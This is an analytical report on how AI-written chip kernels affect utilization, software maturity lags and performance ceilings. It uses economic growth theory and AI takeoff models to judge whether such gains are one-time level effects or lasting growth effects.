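# One-time gains, shorter lags and higher ceilings in software optimization for AI chips

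## Chips, kernels, utilization and three kinds of gain

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Better software can get considerably more useful work out of a chip that is already installed. Specialist engineers used to write that software by hand, but AI systems now write some of it. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods for getting AI systems to write it well. If AI learns to write excellent chip code, will AI progress keep speeding up, or will it jump once and then continue at its old pace?

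The reason to expect lasting acceleration is a feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that improves AI software, which produces better AI that improves the software further, all without new hardware. It gives roughly even odds that such a loop would accelerate progress, based on how efficiency has risen with research effort in several areas of software. Chip code is part of that software, but the chip's top speed limits how much the code can improve.

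### Why chips fall short of their peak

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the chip. Language models spend most of their running time in a few kinds of kernel, chiefly those for matrix multiplication and attention. Attention relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others. Writing a kernel that comes near the chip's performance limit takes expert knowledge of the hardware, and Yu and colleagues note that the result often suits only one chip architecture.

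That limit is the peak throughput, the most arithmetic a chip can do per second in a given number format. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues derive it for Nvidia's H100 in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these numbers gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats such as BF16. The peak doubles in the 8-bit format FP8, which stores each number less precisely.

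Real programs get less, often because the arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory. *All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows how to work out when this happens. An H100 can load 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it must do about 300 operations on every byte it loads to stay busy. A matrix multiplication in a language model does roughly as many operations per byte as it has tokens to process at once. With 300 tokens or more, the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. With 30, memory keeps the chip from getting above about a tenth of its peak, and a better kernel for the same 30 tokens would not change that.

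Waiting for other chips works the same way, with a slower link. The textbook's example splits one matrix multiplication across two TPUs that each compute half and then exchange partial results. Each chip does 197 trillion operations per second, while the link carries 45 billion bytes per second. The exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the dimension along which the chips split the matrices exceeds 8,755. Good software can hide much of this wait by computing and communicating at the same time, but the slower of the two still determines the total time.

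Parts of a chip can also sit idle while they wait for its slower units. Attention needs exponentials as well as matrix products, and different circuits compute them. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, each processing block can do 8,192 matrix operations per cycle but only 16 exponentials. It calculates that the matrix products and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles for a typical piece of the attention computation. A kernel that did one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time. The paper's kernel overlaps the two and moves some of the exponentials to other circuits, reaching 71% of peak at best.

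Power and heat limits reduce achievable throughput further. The peak figure assumes the chip's highest clock rate, but a chip under heavy load slows down to stay within those limits. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an H100 during a long matrix multiplication and found an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, compared with 1.83 billion in the specification. At that rate, a kernel that kept the matrix units busy in every cycle would still reach only 74% of peak. In a stress test of Nvidia's newer B300, reported in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the power limiter was active in 99.3% of samples and the clock fell as low as 0.96 billion cycles per second.

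### Kernel utilization and MFU

Utilization can mean two different percentages. Kernel utilization is the share of peak throughput that one kernel achieves while it runs. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak throughput that a whole training run uses for the arithmetic the model needs (a FLOP is one floating-point operation). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives MFU as tokens per second times the operations the model requires per token, divided by peak throughput.

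Suppose one training step takes 100 milliseconds. The chip spends 50 of them multiplying matrices at 80% of peak, 20 on operations that involve almost no arithmetic, and 30 waiting for data from other chips. The matrix kernel's utilization is 80%, but the run's MFU is 40%. If an engineer makes that kernel 10% faster, the step shrinks to about 95.5 milliseconds and MFU rises to about 42%. Training runs often repeat some calculations to save memory, and MFU doesn't count the repeats. If repeats made up a quarter of the arithmetic in the original step, the kernel's utilization would still be 80%, but MFU would be 30%.

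Real training runs show a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at around 30–50%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on B300 chips, measured against a BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Zadouri and colleagues' 71% for a single attention kernel is measured against nearly the same peak.

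Calculating MFU also requires a correct count of the model's operations. At Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues found an internal job with a reported MFU of 54%, which looked like one of the best in the fleet. The software had assumed that parts of the model were wider than they were, and the corrected MFU was 18%.

### Where the gains enter

A simple product shows where better chip code can help:

useful output = number of chips × peak throughput × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

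The number of chips, multiplied by peak throughput per chip and by utilization, gives the physical computation done per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply these quantities by training time to estimate how much computation went into a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the model performance gained per operation, and physical computation adjusted for it is called effective compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) divides efficiency in a similar way and groups kernels, scheduling, communication overlap and utilization into one "systems" factor.

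Most kernel work contributes by raising utilization, the only factor here that can never exceed 1. It can still contribute in more than one way.

The simplest kind of gain is a rise in mature efficiency, the level at which utilization on a given chip flattens out after long tuning. If engineers raise utilization from 40% to 50%, the chip's output rises by a quarter and stays there. The gain can be large if the software was bad to begin with, but each fix can be made only once. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics training run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on, and removing it raised utilization 2.5-fold.

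Better software can also arrive sooner. The maturity lag is the time between a chip's deployment and the arrival of software that runs on it at mature efficiency. In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, because the software was still maturing and the hardware was unreliable. Patel and Nishball expect some such delay with every new architecture. Part of the reason is that old code may not run at all. Zadouri and colleagues point out that Blackwell does not support the previous generation's matrix instructions. The balance between a chip's units also shifts, so a kernel tuned around one bottleneck may meet a different one on the next chip. Blackwell doubled matrix throughput and left the exponential units unchanged; a revised version, Blackwell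 Ultra, then doubled the exponential units. According to Nvidia figures in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), the next generation, Rubin, doubles Blackwell's matrix throughput per cycle and quadruples its rate for 16-bit exponentials. If AI can do in weeks the retuning that took people a year, every new chip becomes fully useful sooner.

The third kind of gain raises the ceiling, which is the highest useful output that tuning can reach with a given chip, number format and algorithm. The original FlashAttention, an earlier relative of Zadouri and colleagues' kernel, raised the ceiling for attention by not writing large intermediate results to main memory. Such an idea can carry over to later chips. A smaller number format raises the ceiling because the same chip can do more operations per second, provided the chip supports the format and the lost precision doesn't harm the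 model's results too much. An algorithm that needs fewer operations for the same result also raises the ceiling, and this gain appears in the formula as algorithmic efficiency.

Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a way to tell how far a chip is from its ceiling, by calculating what the hardware should achieve on a given workload and then running the real model. If the model falls short of the calculated performance, there is still software work to do.

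### How much room utilization has

Raising utilization from 50% to 100% doubles output. After that, utilization can't rise any further, however capable the AI that writes the kernels is. A run at 25% has two doublings left, and one at 20% has a little over two.

In practice there is less room for improvement. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s and B200s can usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak, while TPUs get closer to 95%. *Posts by Evan Masters* describes a similar distinction that AMD makes for its own chips, between peak throughput, the highest throughput a chip can sustain, and what it typically attains on a fixed set of matrix multiplications. If 85% is the practical limit, a run at 50% of peak can gain at most a factor of 1.7. A whole training run has less to gain than that, because it also has to move data between chips and do work that involves little arithmetic.

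The best kernels already run close to the hardware's limit. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, profiled one of their attention kernels on a B200 and found the matrix units active in about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Eliminating the remaining idle time would speed up the kernel by only 3.7% at the same clock rate. Any further speedup would require a faster clock or less arithmetic.

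For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2–6 per year, which means it doubles every five months to a year. The computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year. When Epoch AI broke down the sources of that growth, it left utilization out because the trend was small and there was little data. So perfect kernels would be worth a lot of money at current spending, but the gain is finite, equal to roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, or perhaps two for a developer with very poor utilization.

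### Recurring and compounding gains

A shorter maturity lag raises output again with every new chip, but this gain doesn't compound, so the bound still applies. In an invented example, a new chip arrives every two years with twice the peak throughput of the last. Software reaches 30% utilization for the first 12 months and 50% for the next 12, an average of 40%. The table gives average output for three successive chips, where 100 is the peak throughput of chip A.

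| Change | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Mature efficiency rises from 50% to 60% | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| Lag falls from 12 months to 3 | 47.5 | 95 | 190 |
| Ceiling doubles once, with chip A | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Ceiling doubles with every chip | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |

Cutting the lag to three months raises output by 19% on chip A and by 19% on chip B, each compared with the same chip under the old lag. The two gains do not multiply, because chip A's gain ends once its software would have matured anyway. Output still doubles from one chip to the next, so a shorter lag is a level effect in the terms of growth theory. Eliminating the lag altogether would raise output by 25% here, which is the most that shortening it can achieve.

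Doubling the ceiling once is a one-time gain like the others, only larger. It differs from them because the next increase builds on it. If every new chip comes with another such doubling, output quadruples with each chip instead of doubling, so the growth rate rises. That requires a steady supply of new ideas, and some sources of them will run out. For example, number formats have already gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and 4 can be halved only twice more.

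### The choice of denominator

The choice of denominator can change which kind of gain an improvement counts as. In Patel and Nishball's figures for training a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s with December 2024 software, MFU was 54% of peak in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. But the FP8 peak is twice as high, so the FP8 run did about 46% more useful arithmetic per second. It also used less energy per token, 2.46 joules compared with 3.63 in BF16.

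MFU can also rise without the chips doing more arithmetic per second. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats and sometimes switched to BF16 alone for debugging. The chips did about as much arithmetic per second either way, but MFU was higher during the BF16 periods because it is measured against the chip's peak speed, which is lower in BF16.

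A new chip, like a new format, can lower a kernel's utilization even when the code is no worse. Blackwell Ultra has a higher 4-bit peak than the original Blackwell, but *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found that its attention kernel did not speed up in proportion, so utilization fell. On one long-sequence test, the newer B300 reached 2,945 trillion operations per second, slightly below the older GB200's 2,998 trillion.

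In the formula above, switching to FP8 raises peak throughput and therefore the ceiling, but utilization drops until engineers have tuned the new kernels. Continuing to divide by the BF16 peak would put Patel and Nishball's FP8 run at 79% and make the whole improvement look like a utilization gain. With a little more tuning, that figure could pass 100%. The limit of one doubling from 50% therefore holds only for a fixed chip and number format. Comparisons across formats need a measure such as tokens per second per chip, for the same model trained to the same quality.

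## Growth theory: what a higher level and a shorter lag do

Economists have long argued over a similar question about countries. If a country becomes more efficient, does it grow faster from then on, or does it get richer once and then grow at its old rate? Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, calls the first a growth effect and the second a level effect. A growth effect changes the slope of an economy's long-run path, while a level effect moves the path up or down without changing its slope.

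Lucas's main example is a barrier to trade. Suppose such an inefficiency lowers a country's output by 5%, which Lucas considers an enormous amount, and the government removes it gradually over ten years. Growth is then about half a percentage point higher per year for a decade, then returns to its earlier rate. Lucas uses the same reasoning to explain why centrally planned economies grew about as fast as market economies despite their waste, since a constant amount of waste lowers output but doesn't slow growth.

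Badly tuned chips fit this pattern. A company stuck at 25% of peak still sees its output per chip double whenever peak throughput doubles.

### What sets long-run growth

Which changes count as growth effects depends on how hard it is to find new ideas once the easier ones are gone. Several theories from around 1990 implied that a permanent increase in the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) tested that prediction against historical data. The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development had grown more than fivefold since 1950, to almost a million, but productivity growth had not risen. Growth in income per person had barely changed for a century. A constant-growth trend fitted to 1880–1929 and extended to 1987 differs from actual income per person that year by only about 5%.

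Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that fits this record, now known as semi-endogenous growth. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a simple version. Let A be the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers. Leaving out an adjustment for duplicated work, the model is:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. If β is positive, growth doubles at first, but the faster rise in A makes each further percentage gain harder, until growth returns to its old rate. By then A is 2^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been, which is 2 times if β is 1 and about 1.26 times if β is 3. Steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps expanding, and the long-run growth rate of A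 equals the workforce's growth rate divided by β.

Economists estimate a positive β in almost every area they have studied. Jones cites a value of about 3 for the US economy as a whole and about 0.2 for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Even for Moore's law, an unusually favorable case, doubling the transistor count took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as it had in the early 1970s.

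Jones's fuller model also has a term for misallocation, the output an economy loses when its workers and equipment are in the wrong places. The term has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when nothing is misallocated. Reducing misallocation can therefore make a country a good deal richer, but it can't keep the country growing. Likewise, chip utilization can't exceed 100%, so raising it can increase output but can't keep output growing.

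The analysis so far takes the growth of research effort as given. The next section covers the case where better kernels supply more computation to AI systems that do research, so that research effort depends partly on the kernels.

### Why a level effect can look like faster growth

A level effect takes time, and growth is faster until it is complete. Lebre de Freitas (2024), in *Economic Growth Models*, compares two textbook economies in which people start to save more. In the Solow model, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate. In the AK model, output is proportional to the stock of capital, so growth stays higher permanently. The two predictions are similar in the short run, so the economies would be hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

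How long the confusion can last varies enormously. In his 1995 tests, Jones estimated that a permanent rise in a country's investment rate lifts growth for eight to ten years at most. Changes in research effort can take much longer to work through. Jones derives a half-life for the adjustment:

half-life = ln((g₀ + g\*) / g₀) / (β × g\*)

Here g₀ is the growth rate just after the change and g\* is the long-run rate. If growth starts at 2% and will end at 1%, half of the difference disappears in 14 years when β is 3, and in 203 years when β is 0.2, as for Moore's law. Fast-moving technologies adjust sooner, because g\* is in the denominator. Chip density grew about 35% per year under Moore's law. If growth doubles from that rate at first, the half-life is about six years, which is still long enough for a one-time increase in effort to be mistaken for a new trend.

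A series of level effects can be even harder to recognize, because growth need not slow down. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) asks how US growth could have been so steady while schooling and research kept expanding. Each increase in schooling temporarily raised growth, and the next increase arrived before the effect had faded, so growth stayed constant at a rate higher than the economy could sustain. In Jones's 2021 accounting, income per person has grown about 2% per year since the 1950s, but only 0.3 percentage points of that came from population growth, the one source in the model that can continue indefinitely. More than 80% came from sources such as longer schooling, a larger share of people in research and less misallocation. Jones describes these numbers as rough, and the misallocation figure is especially uncertain.

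Something similar could happen with chips. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has increased by 36% per year. Imagine a company whose utilization starts at 20% and improves by 15% per year, reaching 23% after one year and about 26% after two. Its output per chip grows 56% per year, with no sign of a slowdown. After ten years, utilization reaches about 80%, roughly the practical limit for a single large matrix multiplication on an H100, and growth drops to 36%. The company can anticipate this drop by tracking utilization separately from peak throughput.

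### A lag between the frontier and practice

The standard model of late adoption comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Their subject was education, and their main evidence was American farmers, among whom the better educated tended to take up productive innovations earlier. They distinguish the technology in use, A, from the theoretical level of technology, T, which is what people would be using if new techniques spread instantly. T grows at a constant rate λ. In their first model, practice is simply where theory was some time ago:

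A(t) = T(t − w) = T₀ × e^(λ(t − w))

The lag w gets shorter as the people who adopt new techniques become better educated.

For chips, T is the best output the newest chip can reach with mature software, A is the output companies actually get, and w is the maturity lag. Skill at writing kernels, whether human or artificial, takes the place of education. The analogy isn't perfect, but it shows where each kind of gain enters the formula. A rise in mature efficiency or a one-time rise in the ceiling multiplies T₀, while faster tuning reduces w. The growth rate of A is λ regardless of T₀ and w, so it changes permanently only if λ changes, for example through repeated increases in the ceiling.

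Cutting the lag by an amount Δ multiplies A by e^(λΔ). If chips double in performance every two years, λ is about 0.35 per year. Cutting the lag from 12 months to 3 then multiplies output by 2^(9/24), a gain of about 30%. Removing the 12-month lag altogether raises output by about 41%, which equals one year of hardware progress and is the most that writing kernels sooner can add. At Epoch AI's slightly slower rate of 36% per year, the gains are 26% and 36%.

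New chips arrive in jumps, while the formula describes smooth progress. If performance doubles with each release and releases are 24 months apart, a company that cuts its lag from 12 months to 3 moves to every new chip nine months earlier. Its output is twice what it would have been for those nine months and the same for the other 15. The 30% is the geometric average over the cycle. If chips were released more often, in smaller steps, the advantage would be steadier, but its average size would not change as long as performance still doubled every two years.

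Nelson and Phelps emphasize that quick adoption brings larger gains when the frontier moves faster. The table applies their formula to different rates of hardware progress.

| Chip performance doubles every | Gain from cutting the lag from 12 months to 3 | Gain from removing the 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14% | 19% |
| 2 years | 30% | 41% |
| 1 year | 68% | 100% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

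The last row shows the difference between speed and skill. If chips stopped improving, a skilled kernel writer could still raise mature efficiency on the existing ones. Once that work was finished, being able to do it quickly would bring no further benefit, because there would be no better chip to adopt.

λ should be the growth rate of performance per chip, because the lag holds back only the improvement from one chip to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, but much of that growth comes from buying more chips, and additional chips of a familiar model don't need new kernels. Using that rate for λ would wrongly imply that cutting the lag from 12 months to 3 doubles output.

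### Growth while the lag is shrinking

Output grows faster than λ while the lag is shrinking. Suppose AI tools shorten the lag by three months per year, from 12 months to 3 over three years. In each of those years, practice advances by 15 months' worth of hardware progress instead of 12. Output per chip then grows 54% per year, compared with 41% if the lag stayed at 12 months.

Sustaining 54% growth in the fourth year would require cutting the lag by another three months, to zero. The lag can't get any shorter than that, because developers can usefully prepare software before a chip arrives but can't get any output from a chip they don't have. Growth then returns to 41%, although the company keeps its higher level. Extrapolating from the first four years would therefore overestimate growth in the fifth.

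### Practice that closes part of the gap

Nelson and Phelps were not quite satisfied with their first model. It makes the lag independent of how profitable the unused techniques are, and it has better education shorten the lag overnight. Their second model drops the fixed lag and lets practice move toward the frontier at a speed that depends on the size of the gap:

dA/dt = Φ × (T − A)

Φ is the speed of adoption, which rises with education. If Φ were 1 per year and the frontier stood still, about 63% of any gap would close within a year.

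Here too, practice ends up growing at λ, whatever Φ is. When practice grows faster than the frontier, the relative gap between them narrows, which slows practice's growth until the two rates match. Practice then stays at a constant fraction Φ/(Φ + λ) of the frontier. Faster adoption (a higher Φ) brings that fraction closer to 1.

With chips that double in performance every two years and a Φ of 1, practice settles at 74% of the frontier. Making adoption four times as fast raises this to 92%, which increases output by 24%. Instant adoption would instead increase output by 35%, a little less than the 41% in the first model. Just after adoption speeds up fourfold, practice grows four times as fast as the frontier, but the extra growth fades quickly. Practice grows 28% faster than the frontier after six months and only 3% faster after a year.

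Speeding up adoption also has diminishing returns. Starting from a Φ of 1, the first doubling of speed raises output by 15%, the second by 8% and the third by 4%. AI that tunes software in a week instead of a month adds little if a month was already short compared with the time it takes chips to improve.

Adoption speed has a growth effect in one known case. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel 2002) compares Nelson and Phelps's second model with a variant in which distant technologies are harder to adopt. In the original, a wide gap always produces rapid catching up, but in the variant, a follower that makes no discoveries of its own has a maximum growth rate, however far behind it is. If that maximum is below λ, the follower keeps falling further behind. Raising it above λ would lift the follower's long-run growth rate to the leader's. The paper's data on 84 countries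 from 1960 to 1995 favored the variant. Its estimates identified 27 countries with too little schooling to keep up with the United States in productivity, and 22 of them did fall further behind.

This could happen with chips only if software caught up so slowly that each new generation was further from maturity than the last. With chips doubling every two years, the maximum catch-up rate would have to be below about 0.35 per year, and tuning would take years. That is conceivable for an unusual chip with few programmers. But the large AI developers tune their software over months, so the variant also predicts a level effect for them.

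### When the chip works while its software improves

In Nelson and Phelps's first model, a company gets nothing extra from a new chip until the lag is over. But companies often start using the chip at once and tune the software as they go. The gain from faster tuning is then smaller than in the model, because the chip already delivers part of its eventual performance during the lag.

The following estimate is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose utilization on each new chip starts at 34% and climbs toward 54%, figures taken from repeated benchmarks on unchanged chips that a later section examines. The climb has a time constant of six months, so about 63% of the remaining improvement arrives every six months. After t months, utilization in percent is:

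u(t) = 54 − 20 × e^(−t/6)

That gives 47% after six months and 51% after a year. Each time the company replaces its chips, utilization drops back to 34% and the climb begins again, which makes a graph of output look like a staircase with rounded steps. If the company keeps each chip for N months, the average over the chip's life is:

average = 54 − 20 × (6/N) × (1 − e^(−N/6))

If the software matured instantly, the average would be 54%. The table compares this with the gradual climb and with tuning that is four times as fast.

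| Chips replaced every | Average utilization | Gain from instant maturity | Gain from tuning four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 50.7% | 7% | 5% |
| 24 months | 49.1% | 10% | 7% |
| 12 months | 45.4% | 19% | 14% |
| 6 months | 41.4% | 31% | 19% |

Even if companies replaced chips so often that the software never improved after the first day, the gain from instant maturity would be at most 59% (54/34 ≈ 1.59). As in the other models, this gain is a level effect.

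The staircase and the lag model depend on hardware in different ways. In the lag model, the average gain depends on how fast performance improves, and the time between releases does not affect it. In the staircase, the result depends only on how often the software has to start over, however large the jump from one chip to the next.

Software tuning may be starting over more often than it used to. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's A100 came out in May 2020, 35 months after the V100. The H100 followed 28 months later, the B200 18 months after that, and the B300 after another 17. These intervals are approximate because some release dates mark an announcement and others the start of sales. The B300 is more a revision of the B200 than a new design, and much of the tuning may carry over, so assuming a full reset to 34% every 17 months is probably too pessimistic.

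Companies don't throw out all their chips whenever a new one appears, either. But because purchases are growing so quickly, most installed computing power is new. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold per year and nobody had retired any chips, 60% of it would be less than a year old. If the six-month climb started when each chip was bought, instant maturity would then add about 13% to the output of the whole stock. That is probably an overestimate, since a chip bought a year after its model's release gets software that others have already tuned.

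### Which version fits

A company choosing between a new chip and an old one can compare their current throughput. In the staircase model, an immature chip running at 34% of its peak outperforms a mature one running at 54% if its peak throughput is at least 1.6 times as high. The B200's 16-bit peak is about 2.2 times the H100's, so it would deliver nearly 40% more throughput on its first day. In such cases the staircase is the better description, and instant maturity would add roughly 10–20%.

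If the new chip's advantage is small, it makes sense to wait. The B300's 16-bit peak is only about 14% higher than the B200's. If its software started at 34%, the B300 would take nearly seven months to overtake a well-tuned B200. The lag model fits better here, although the small difference between the chips also means there is less to gain from adopting the new one early.

Buyers may also wait for reasons that the comparison leaves out. In the GB200 NVL72 delay that Patel and Nishball reported, the chips were more than twice as fast as an H100 on paper, so low utilization alone would not have been a reason to wait. But the hardware was also unreliable, and a run that keeps crashing may never finish, however fast its kernels are. The 30% gain from cutting a 12-month lag to 3 months therefore assumes that software causes at least nine months of the delay. If hardware faults would have held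 up adoption for six months anyway, perfect software could cut the lag only to six months, and the gain would be 19%.

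## Takeoff models: how each gain changes the path of AI progress

When AI does AI research, faster kernels let the same chips run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, and some of those researchers' discoveries improve the software further. Takeoff models of this feedback loop are based on Jones's semi-endogenous growth equation, but research effort rises with the quality of the AI, so one efficiency gain can help produce the next.

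### How the models represent efficiency

Most takeoff models follow Open Philanthropy's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report by Tom Davidson. It measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Research by people and AI systems raises the first two quantities, and a growing economy pays for the third. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of it. In the median simulation, AI goes from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it in about three years.

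This model has no separate term for chip utilization, which could count as either software or computation per dollar without changing the product. In the simplest version, where AI does no research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so raising utilization from 50% to 100% would move the end point about seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, gives software and hardware separate equations. For software efficiency S, the equation is:

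growth rate of S = θ × (research spending)^λ / S^φ

θ sets how productive research is, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Hardware efficiency H, the computation a dollar of chips provides, follows an equation of the same form. GATE also gives both a limit. It multiplies each growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the limit. Halfway there, counting in doublings, the factor is one half.

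Effective compute E then changes according to:

dE/dt = E × (growth rate of S) − δ × E + (spending on new chips) × H × S

The first term applies software gains to every chip already installed. The second removes chips that wear out or become obsolete, at a rate δ of around 30% per year. Hardware gains appear only in the third term, because a better chip design doesn't improve the chips a company already owns.

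Kernel tuning fits neither pattern well. A general algorithm behaves like GATE's software because it helps on both old and new chips. But a kernel tuned for Blackwell does nothing for a company's H100s, and it may not run on the next architecture. Its benefit fades as the Blackwell chips retire, and at a retirement rate of 30% per year, about half are gone after two years. Counting that kernel as part of S would treat a gain on one chip generation as permanent.

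GATE also assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly its 16-bit peak. S must therefore implicitly include any shortfall from that peak.

### The software feedback loop

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, leaves hardware progress out. It starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, holds computing power fixed, and follows software alone:

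dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is the research labor that AI supplies, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a, b, c and d are constants. λ is again the exponent for parallel research, not the growth rate of the frontier as in Nelson and Phelps's model. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β.

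Combining the three equations makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λα − β). Better software supplies more researchers, which raises growth, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it. The ratio of the two exponents is the returns to software R&D:

r = λα / β

The median values give an r of 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already made the central question the value of r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input doubles software twice, which gives four times as much AI labor, and the next doubling of input takes less time than the last. If r is 0.5, AI labor rises by only 41% and the next doubling takes longer.

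Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to about 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and techniques applied after training add further gains. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger machines on which to find new algorithms, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits. The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

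The model also includes an initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research, with a median factor of 8. In the model, the chance of more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace happening within one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years is about 20%.

### Chip efficiency in the 2026 models

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave humans as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks. Lasting acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45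 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

A better kernel would count as efficiency here. It would multiply a constant in the efficiency equation and leave the returns unchanged.

Kernel gains could nevertheless distort the estimate of those returns. Tadepalli's main source infers efficiency progress from the falling price of running open models, after removing hardware improvements. Better kernels can also lower that price. If utilization had been rising by 15% per year, as in the previous section's hypothetical company, it would account for 0.14 of the 0.92 that Tadepalli uses as the yearly growth rate of efficiency, in logarithmic units. Removing it would lower the estimated returns from 1.07, just above the threshold, to 0.91, just below it. The real distortion is probably smaller, because Tadepalli's other sources measure training efficiency, usually by counting operations, and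 that count doesn't depend on how fast the chip performs them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to modeling the gains separately. They expect "growth spurts" if AI is better at improving some parts of its software than others, partly because some parts have low ceilings. Their example is kernel efficiency, which can at most double if it is now at 50%.

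Another reason is that the parts that improve more slowly come to account for most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute use adds up. If each uses half the compute, doubling the efficiency of one raises overall efficiency by a third, and eliminating its compute use entirely only doubles overall efficiency. Even an excellent attention kernel can therefore speed up a training run only so much if the rest of the run stays the same.

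But neither these models nor the earlier ones distinguish a one-time rise in utilization from a shorter maturity lag or a higher ceiling for a particular chip. Their equations can still show what each gain would do.

### A one-time rise in utilization

The following derivation is original to this report but based on Davidson and Houlden's equations. If better kernels multiply the useful work of every chip by m, the company can run m times as many AI researchers and m times as many experiments, so L and C both rise by a factor of m. Research input then rises by a factor of m^α × m^(1−α) = m, which multiplies the speed of software progress by m^λ.

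If m is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, progress becomes about 27.5% faster. Half of that gain comes from the extra researchers and half from the extra experiments. The gain is smaller than 50% because some of the additional work duplicates other work.

In this model the speed of progress depends only on the current level of software. A utilization gain therefore makes software follow the same path faster, and the company reaches in 10 months a level that would otherwise have taken almost 13. The long-run effect depends on r.

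With r below 1, progress slows as software improves. The growth rates of the two paths converge, and the faster path's lead eventually settles at a factor of m^(λ/(β − λα)). This is a level effect, but it can be very large and take a long time to build up. With r exactly 1, the growth rate on each path stays constant, so the 27.5% increase is permanent and the gain is a growth effect.

With r above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and the equations without a ceiling reach infinity at a finite date, often called the blow-up. The gain divides the time remaining until the blow-up by m^λ, which cuts it by about 22% in this example. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to reach infinity, but the date still helps measure how far a gain moves the curve.

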